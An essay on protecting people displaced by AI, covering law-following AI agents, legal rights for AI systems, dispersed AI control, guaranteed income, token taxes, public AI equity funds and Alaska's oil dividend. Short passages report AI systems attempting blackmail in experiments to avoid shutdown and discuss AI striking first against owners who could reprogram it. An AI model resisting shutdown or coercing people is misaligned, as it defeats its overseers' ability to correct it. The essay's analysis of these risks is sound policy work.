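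### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace officials who might refuse an illegal order, the machines could be designed to refuse it too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey important laws even when their users tell them not to. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law whenever it benefited their owner, and they think the case for law-following agents is especially strong in government work. Under their proposal, the law would give these agents duties without giving them rights.

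Suppose a tribunal orders Anna's benefits agency to pay her, and the minister tells the agency's AI to ignore the order. A law-following AI would refuse to withhold her money. If the same model ran every benefits office, the minister could not get round the refusal by finding a more obedient clerk. Using one model would solve the coordination problem that Dragu and Polborn describe, because its copies would not have to guess what the others will do. It would also create a new weakness, because retraining that model would change the behaviour of every office at once.

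Some developers have published rules along these lines. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included persecution and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate.

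These rules are voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and acknowledges that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A government that wanted an obedient model might ask for a specialised one. The constitution also asks Claude not to resist legitimate oversight, including retraining or shutdown. This is sensible, because an AI that fought its developers whenever it thought they were wrong could do enormous damage. But it means that a refusal may only delay an owner who can change or replace the model.

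The method also depends on training that does not yet work reliably. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that today's systems sometimes pursue bad goals, and that some have attempted blackmail in experiments to avoid being shut down. An agent could also misunderstand the law and refuse a legitimate order. For example, if it wrongly concluded that a tax was unconstitutional and stopped collecting it, the people who relied on that revenue would suffer first.

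An AI that always follows the law protects people only as well as the law does. If parliament repealed Anna's statute, the agent would stop paying her. In the Cherokee case, such an agent would have had to refuse to enforce Georgia's laws after the *Worcester* judgment. But by 1838 the Senate had ratified a removal treaty, so the agent might have helped to round people up, unless its designers had told it to question whether the treaty was valid. Giving AI that much discretion would make it a kind of unelected constitutional court. O'Keefe's proposal therefore works best against rulers who break the law and does little about those with enough support to change it.

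A ruler who already controlled the machines would have no reason to accept agents that might refuse his orders. Legislators would therefore have to require such agents while courts and human officials could still enforce the requirement, and outsiders would need a way to check which model each agency was actually using.

### A legal order that AI and its owners also need

Another hope is that powerful actors will preserve the law because they rely on it themselves. The owners of AI companies need courts to protect their shares and enforce their contracts. If a government could cancel a redundant worker's shares, these owners might worry that it would cancel theirs next. Supporters often extend this argument to AI systems, which they expect to work through existing firms and markets as long as the systems gain more that way than by breaking away.

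*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed legal case for including AI. Its main aim is to prevent violent conflict between people and AI systems that have human-level abilities and goals of their own. At present, the owner can shut down or reprogram such a system whenever its goals differ from the owner's. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and so do the people who fear it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

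One proposal would give AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue over harm, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from trade. Suppose an AI could seize resources worth 50 units today or earn 5 units a year by trading. After ten years, it would have earned as much from trading as it could have seized, and it would still be earning. The AI would also have something that a court could take away if it broke the law.

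Arbel and colleagues develop that last idea by proposing "A-corps", companies that people own but AI agents run. Each company would hold the money and computing power its agents needed to pursue their goals, so the prospect of paying damages would give the agents a reason to obey the law. Courts could also trace each company's actions to its human owners.

It is less clear that any of this would help people with nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people cannot credibly promise AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because those protections benefit one side only at the other's expense. Income support has the same weakness, because a government or an AI company loses the money it pays to someone who offers nothing in return. In *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, Leeson and Suarez (2016) apply similar reasoning to King John's bargain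 with his barons, arguing that limits on a ruler last when both sides gain from the exchange.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to trade for longer than many expect. Even if AI is better at everything, its time may be so valuable that it does best to leave less important tasks to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. If an AI could spend an hour either cleaning an office or doing research worth $1,000, it would gain by paying a person anything less than $1,000 to clean the office.

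But developers can make more AI. If another copy and its robot cost $1 an hour to run and can clean an office in an hour, nobody will pay a person more than $1 to clean it. Someone who needs two hours would earn at most 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage implies that she could still find a trade worth making, but not that it would pay enough to live on. She would still be economically redundant by the definition used here.

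Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AI rights would also make people richer by speeding up growth. Even if AI agents consumed half of all resources, people would eventually have more than in an economy of unfree AI labour. If the economy grew at 5 per cent a year with AI rights and 3 per cent without them, it would be twice as large with them after about 36 years. From then on, people's half would be larger than the whole economy would have been without AI rights.

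The essay proposes to reduce inequality by taxing large fortunes and redistributing the money. That would work if the state were willing and able to tax the owners of AI, and perhaps AI agents as well, but this is in doubt when power is concentrated. An analogy with pensioners doesn't resolve the doubt. American workers pay for pensions without feeling devoted to old people, partly because emigrating or breaking the law would be worse. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to become old. Neither reason would lead an AI agent to tolerate the tax, and it could campaign for repeal without breaking any law.

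American history also gives reason for caution, because the Constitution protected people who had the power to disrupt it, sometimes at the expense of people who did not. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that the Constitution has lasted partly because it reassured powerful groups that the government would not take their property. The clause it studies requires the government to pay for property it takes, which at the time protected slaveholders' claims to own people. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast) concludes that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, apart from the issue of slavery, and became so again for white men after the Civil War.

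In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) think constitutions generally need to protect people who feel threatened by an elected government, because those people may support a coup. If this is right, a constitution that let voters whose work AI has made unnecessary tax AI owners very heavily might not last. One that limited those taxes would be more stable but would leave less money for everyone else.

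A state can also take one group's property while upholding property law for others. Cherokee families owned farms, houses and livestock, and some owned slaves. Georgia took their land while protecting the titles of white landowners, who saw no threat to themselves. The shared interest in property protects weaker owners only if powerful owners think they could lose their own property in the same way.

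Property law also protects people in proportion to what they own. The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, so most people who lost their jobs would have little for it to protect. Shares in a fund would probably be safer than a benefit that parliament can cut, because a government that confiscated them would frighten other investors. But the government could reduce the shares' value more quietly, by issuing new shares to someone else or taxing small holdings more heavily than large ones.

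### Spreading control of AI

If nobody controlled enough AI to rule alone, powerful actors might keep some of their old reasons for restraint. Drago and Laine favour spreading AI widely for this reason. Cities, unions, churches and small companies could use their own AI systems to expose violations, plan joint resistance or do essential work that a ruler could not easily replace. Chilton and Versteeg found that constitutional rights work better when organisations can defend them, which also supports giving such groups some power of their own.

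How much this helps depends on what the ruler needs. Suppose five independent companies supply AI, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order. If the ruler needs all five, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

If any one of them can do the job, all five have to refuse, and the chance of that is

0.2⁵ = 0.03 per cent

A ruler who wants to stop people's benefits or watch their messages may need only one willing supplier. More companies could then make things worse, because he would have more chances to find a willing one. Dispersed control works better when each group runs something the ruler cannot do without, such as a regional power grid, or can protect itself against an AI that someone else controls.

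Owning a small model might not give people that kind of power. A village with a few computers might get excellent legal advice from its AI and still be unable to stop a government with a million times as much computing power. Few companies can afford to build large data centres, so control may concentrate again even if everyone starts with the same software.

Spreading the most capable systems would be dangerous too. A system that could help a town resist a dictator might also help a small group make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Limiting access to the most dangerous abilities reduces that risk, but whoever controls access would also need to be restrained.

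Dispersing control of AI could also make it harder to support people whose work is no longer needed. Their support would depend on taxing the owners of AI, and a company that can resist an unlawful government order may also be able to resist a lawful tax demand. If control were spread across many countries, AI companies could move to whichever taxed them least. To pay everyone an income, a state would need real power over these companies, and its citizens would have to be able to take that power away at the next election.

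## Which rights have been proposed for people displaced by AI, and would they hold?

People who propose new rights for displaced workers disagree about whether those workers most need a job, an income or part-ownership of the machines. None of the main proposals is law yet. The table presents each one as if legislators had enacted it roughly as its supporters describe it.

| Proposed right | Who would owe it | Main cost | Who could sue | How it could lose its effect without repeal |
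|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger right to work | The state | Training, subsidies or public jobs | Usually nobody who simply lacks a job | The state runs courses that lead nowhere |
| Freedom from automation | Employers | Wages for work that machines do more cheaply | Dismissed employees | Employers file reports saying they considered the alternatives |
| Freedom from work | Nobody yet | Unknown | Nobody yet | It has no legal content to lose |
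| Guaranteed income | The state | Payments to some or all adults | Anyone refused a payment | Inflation shrinks the payment, or officials add conditions |
| Share of AI wealth | AI companies, then a public fund | Part of the companies' value | People the fund fails to pay | The fund pays out less, or the government spends the money |
| Share of computing power | AI companies | Capacity they could have sold | Depends on the statute | Companies supply older or slower models |

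### A stronger right to work

Article 6 of the ICESCR already recognises a right to work. *Introduction to the Human Economy* (Bueno, 2017) explains that this right requires states to pursue full employment, give people equal access to jobs and not force anyone to work. It doesn't require them to find a job for everyone who wants one.

In *AI, Unemployment, and Human Rights*, Siddiqui (2026) argues that governments must also protect workers against foreseeable threats, including AI, for example through labour protections and training. But she accepts that the standard is low, because a government can comply by making a reasonable effort, even an unsuccessful one. About 30 countries let people complain to the UN committee that monitors the treaty, and its findings are not binding.

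A government could guarantee everyone a job. In the GovAI seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale pointed out that a guaranteed job at $7.25 an hour is a very different promise from one at $15.

France tried something similar in 1848, when a revolutionary government opened national workshops for unemployed workers. Bueno recounts that it could not find enough work for them and ended up paying people to do nothing. It closed the workshops within months, which set off an uprising in Paris that killed thousands.

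If machines can do nearly everything more cheaply, a guaranteed job would largely be a way to pay people on condition that they show up. Some people would still want one for the routine and social contact. But a government that wanted to save money could make the jobs unpleasant enough to discourage people from taking them, as English officials once did with workhouses.

### A right to be free from automation

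In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat argues instead that the law should require, or at least encourage, employers to try every way of saving jobs and wages before they automate. He calls this a qualified freedom because it would not ban automation. The freedom would also include a right to know whether a machine produced something and a right to keep people in charge of important decisions.

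Bhorat gives the example of Pick n Pay, a South African supermarket chain that tested self-checkout machines in 2016. It abandoned the trial after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. The workers won without a new legal right, so this is better evidence for strong unions than for new rights.

It is clear who owes the duty and to whom, but "every way" of saving a job is too vague for a court to apply consistently. Automation is also hard to define. Gale raised this objection to a tax on robots, pointing out that if a robot is any device that saves labour, a washing machine is one too.

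Suppose Anna, the invoice clerk, earned €30,000 a year and the software that replaced her costs €5,000. Keeping her would cost the freight company an extra €25,000 a year, or €500,000 for twenty clerks like her. A new competitor that had never hired clerks would owe the duty to nobody and could charge less. The government could subsidise the freight company, but covering the €25,000 would cost more than paying Anna income support of €1,200 a month, which comes to €14,400 a year.

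A duty like this could slow layoffs, which is useful if new jobs are coming, but it does nothing for school leavers who have never been hired.

### Bueno's freedom from work

Bueno doubts that any economy can give everyone decent work they have freely chosen. He would rather reduce how much people need to work. He says an activity creates "human benefits" if it helps people get things such as food, housing and health care, and "human costs" if it takes them away. A pesticide that saves farm labour may make food cheaper, but if it also pollutes the water, other people have to work to pay for the cleanup.

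This gives governments a useful way to judge automation. If AI doubles output but rents also double, people may need as much money as before to keep a home. But Bueno describes his article as a theoretical framework rather than a practical legal proposal, and it meets none of the six conditions for a right that changes conduct. For example, nobody has a duty to free anyone from work.

He is also more cautious about a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, than his title suggests. It would free people from bad jobs, but he worries it might also draw them away from hard, valuable ones such as nursing. This concern is serious now but will be less so if machines can do most of the nursing.

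Without an income, freedom from work leaves people who are already redundant simply unemployed. Bueno's idea would help them most by limiting the conditions that officials can attach to benefits. If an economy no longer needs their work, it is hard to justify stopping their payments for not looking for a job.

### A guaranteed income

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei supports long-term income payments if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that could cause that reduction. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. He would first try measures that keep people in work, such as tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take a lower-paid job.

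Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's accompanying proposals and links them to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, the government would widen access to investment accounts and fund retraining. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance. Basic income is only a possibility under "unprecedented" unemployment, and the company says it is less certain what would work then.

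The unemployment rate is a poor trigger on its own, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Suppose 96 of 100 workers have jobs and the other four are looking. If ten of the 96 lose their jobs and eight of them give up looking, six people are officially unemployed out of a workforce of 92, a rate of 6.5 per cent. If all ten had kept looking, the rate would be 14 per cent. Anthropic recognises the problem and suggests also watching wages, the share of people in the workforce and labour's share of national income.

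German politicians are also beginning to discuss basic income. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks it deserves serious consideration, and that his digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested it could cushion the disruption. Neither has proposed a law. Merz's cabinet had approved tougher penalties for benefit claimants less than a year earlier, so it would be premature to rely on these remarks before there is a bill.

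Amodei and the German ministers describe a policy that a government might adopt, not a right. A legislature could fairly easily make it a right by passing a statute as exact as the one Anna needed. A guaranteed income would then meet the first four conditions better than any other proposal in the table, but paying for it would be difficult.

### Who would pay?

Suppose a country has 10 million adults and produces $1 trillion a year. Guaranteeing each adult $15,000 would cost $150 billion, or 15 per cent of output. If wages make up 60 per cent of output and the government taxes them at 30 per cent, it collects

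30% × 60% × $1,000 billion = $180 billion

That covers the guarantee and leaves $30 billion for everything else. If AI then reduces wages to 20 per cent of output, the same tax yields

30% × 20% × $1,000 billion = $60 billion

The government is now $90 billion short of the guarantee alone, although the country is as rich as before.

It could not realistically close the gap by taxing wages more. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have a formula for the most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of output:

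wage share ÷ (1 + *e* × wage share)

Here *e* measures how much people cut back on taxed work as the tax rises. If *e* is 0.5 and wages are 20 per cent of output, the maximum is 18 per cent, which looks like enough. To raise that much, the government would have to take about 91 per cent of every wage, and output would shrink as people gave up working.

The other $800 billion of income goes to the owners of capital, such as shares, land and data centres. An extra 15 per cent tax on this income would replace the $120 billion the government lost. If owners could move half of the income to where the government couldn't tax it, the rate on the other half would have to be 30 per cent. The government could instead tax what owners buy. Gale told the seminar that a tax on consumption combined with a basic income can favour poorer people more than an income tax does, but a consumption tax collects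 nothing from profits that owners keep reinvesting.

Growth would make the guarantee much easier to fund. If output doubled and wages stayed at 20 per cent of it, the tax on wages would bring in $120 billion. A tax of just under 2 per cent on capital income would cover the remaining $30 billion. But a government that could not tax capital would still fall short.

The government could save money by paying only people who earn less than $15,000. If 3 million adults earned more than that and the rest earned nothing, the cost would fall to $105 billion. But the government would then have to check everyone's income, which went badly with Robodebt and with South Africa's grant for unemployed adults.

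### Token taxes

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI. Tokens are the small chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that language models read and produce, and many AI companies bill customers for them. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Amodei suggested such a tax in an interview with Axios in May 2025, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes the most detailed case for it.

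The main attraction of the tax is that the country where the customer lives would collect it. An American company can record its profits in a tax haven, but it cannot easily hide that its customers are in Argentina. The tax would therefore help countries with no big AI companies of their own.

The firms that run the data centres would check the number of tokens to stop companies from under-reporting it. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, much as Norway sets a standard price when it taxes oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. A company could also avoid the tax by running a free, downloadable model on its own computers.

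A bigger problem for displaced workers is that only final consumers would pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, because taxing it could discourage investment. The freight company that replaced Anna would therefore pay no tax on its invoicing software, while she would pay tax if she used a chatbot to look for a job.

The tax might not raise much either. If consumers in the example country spent $50 billion a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would bring in $5 billion, about 3 per cent of the cost of the guarantee. Irwin and colleagues argue that revenue would be steadier than under a tax on computation, because a more efficient model uses less computation to produce the same number of tokens. But that is true only if the tax is a fixed sum per token, and they define it as a percentage of the price, so revenue would fall if companies passed their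 savings on to customers.

Smaller countries would also need to withstand pressure from the United States, which threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries act together and introduce the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. Both suggestions are sensible, but a token tax seems better as a supplement to a tax on capital than as a replacement for one.

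### A share of the companies

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed several ways of making everyone a part-owner of the AI economy. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) suggested an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give the fund new shares equal to 2.5 per cent of their value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the cash and shares to every adult citizen.

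He estimated that each of 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. The arithmetic works if his assumptions do. He started with companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion, assumed that both would double, and took off 15 per cent because the tax would make them less attractive to own:

2.5% × 85% × $160 trillion ÷ 250 million = $13,600

Paying in shares has an advantage over taxing profits, because companies can hide profits or move them abroad, while a share price is public. People's shares also rise in value if AI makes the company richer. Gale liked the idea but expected wealthy people to move money into assets the tax did not cover, such as art and gold. Altman told the same seminar that his policy ideas were "probably bad" and that people should take his technological predictions more seriously.

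Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 with a bill that would transfer half the ownership of the largest AI companies to a public fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Roll Call reports. A seven-person commission nominated by the president would manage the fund and vote its shares. Newsday reports that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

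At current valuations, even half of the AI industry would therefore pay people far less than they need to live on. The bill would also let the government spend some of the money on education, health care and housing, which could help people but makes it less certain how much each person would receive. Because the president would choose the commissioners, the fund could give one politician a good deal of influence over every major AI company.

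The idea of giving the public a stake in AI companies has some support across party lines, but there is no agreed mechanism. President Trump said in June that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for this. In July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give 5 per cent of their shares to a public fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

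Anthropic announced a voluntary fund in October, starting with 5 per cent of its shares if stockholders approve. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, cites reports valuing the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make the shares worth $75 billion to $100 billion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, split among all 340 million Americans, each person would get $11 to $15 a year. Shares already given to the fund would be hard to take back, but the board decides whether to contribute more as the company's value grows.

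### A share of the computers

Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or donate, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that by May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own.

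Someone with a good business idea might do well with a share of an AI company's computing time. Most people would have to sell their share to pay the rent, and millions of others would be selling at the same time. If a company's computers earned $20 billion a year, a share for each of 10 million adults would be worth $2,000 a year, or $1,000 if new data centres halved the price of computing. The law would also have to specify the model, its speed and when people could use it. Otherwise, the company could give them whatever its paying customers didn't want.

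OpenAI has since proposed treating access to AI as a basic necessity like literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. OpenAI describes the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI earlier lobbied against a California safety bill that included a public computing cluster. OpenAI may have objected mainly to state regulation of AI, but its lobbying is still a reason not to rely on a company's general support for a right.

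### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. Voters had amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. The constitution allows the state to invest the fund's principal but not spend it. A separate statute created the yearly dividend and based it on the fund's average earnings over five years.

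This looked like a strong right. Residents knew they qualified, anyone could calculate the payment, and the dividend was popular. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings for government spending.

Oil prices then fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, leaving each resident with $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the statute required the state to pay the full amount without a new vote each year.

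The state supreme court unanimously rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but not for dividends coming out of it. Legislators therefore have to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

They have not repealed the old formula, but they approve a different amount. Residents got $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. The 2022 and 2024 figures include one-off help with energy costs. According to the bill summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the 2025 dividend was $1,000 and the fund held over $89 billion. The old formula would have paid nearly $4,000 that year.

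The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much.

Alaska's legislators had a reasonable case for the cuts, because the state has no income tax and the money helped pay for schools and other services. Residents also didn't depend on the dividend for their whole income. But a fund for people displaced by AI would face the same competition for money, and its recipients would have no wages to make up for a cut.

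### How to draft a more durable right

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but leaves the payments to yearly politics. A constitution could instead require the payments. Altman also proposed a constitutional amendment, but his would set the permitted range of the tax, partly to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money". A minimum rate would protect recipients, while a maximum would protect owners and might make them more willing to accept the system. But a maximum could also prevent a majority whose work is no longer needed from voting for an adequate income.

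Automatic funding would have helped in Alaska. The basic income campaigner Scott Santens proposes that large companies issue new shares worth 1.5 per cent of their value every year to a fund that pays everyone about $365 a month. The law would also need to make the payments automatic, so that nobody had to vote for them each year.

American Social Security already works this way, and it has two weaknesses. Most of its money comes from a tax on wages, so its revenue would fall if AI replaced workers. Congress can also change who qualifies. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of a man it had deported for past membership in the Communist Party, although he had paid into the system for 19 years. The Court ruled 5–4 that his contributions had not given him a property right to the benefits.

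Payments also need to rise over time. Linking them to average wages would be a mistake if AI pushed wages down. Linking them to prices would preserve their buying power, but recipients would fall further behind the owners of AI. The third option is to link them to national output, as *American Equity*, an earlier post by Altman, did in proposing to give every adult citizen an annual share of GDP. If output per adult tripled after inflation, a price link would keep the $15,000 guarantee at $15,000, which would then cost 5 per cent of output. An output link would raise it to $45,000, and it would still cost 15 per cent.

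A fixed sum and a private right of action would help, as they would in Anna's case. But Wielechowski also had a formula from which anyone could calculate the shortfall, and he lost because the legislature controlled the money. The right to sue is much more useful when the law has already authorised the payment.

Timing may matter most, because workers' bargaining power may not last. Mureithi quotes a German basic income campaigner, Kirsten Herrmann, who wants the payments in place before a jobs crisis. Altman's fund would be a compromise, because legislators would pass it early but start with small payments and reach the full tax rate only when the economy had grown by 50 per cent. A version for displaced workers could also increase payments as labour's share of national income fell, because the economy could grow slowly while wages collapsed.

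### The case against locking it in

Legislators who act early could easily choose the wrong remedy. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, who runs Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs there over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. If she is right, Germany mostly needs retraining, and a permanent income for every adult would be a very expensive way to provide it.

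Amodei describes a similar problem with AI safety laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought detailed rules would probably miss the most important risks, so it supported disclosure requirements instead. By 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. Anthropic also warns that AI may make some of its economic proposals inadequate before anyone can put them into practice.

Writing a right into a constitution makes mistakes harder to correct. A constitutional tax on tokens would be useless if companies stopped charging for them. A fixed payment of $15,000 might be too little if rents rose, or might discourage too many people from working if employers still needed them. Another objection is democratic, since today's voters would be deciding how much a future majority could spend on schools or hospitals.

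These are good reasons not to put a tax rate or a sum of money in a constitution, but weaker reasons to leave out the duty. A constitution could require the state to provide every adult with enough to live on and to pay for it from whatever sources of income the economy has. Ordinary laws could then set the amount and the taxes, with a review every few years.

The constitution should also specify what happens if legislators can't agree on a payment. In Alaska, residents get no dividend unless legislators approve one. If last year's payment continued automatically, adjusted for inflation, legislators who wanted to cut it would have to vote openly to do so.
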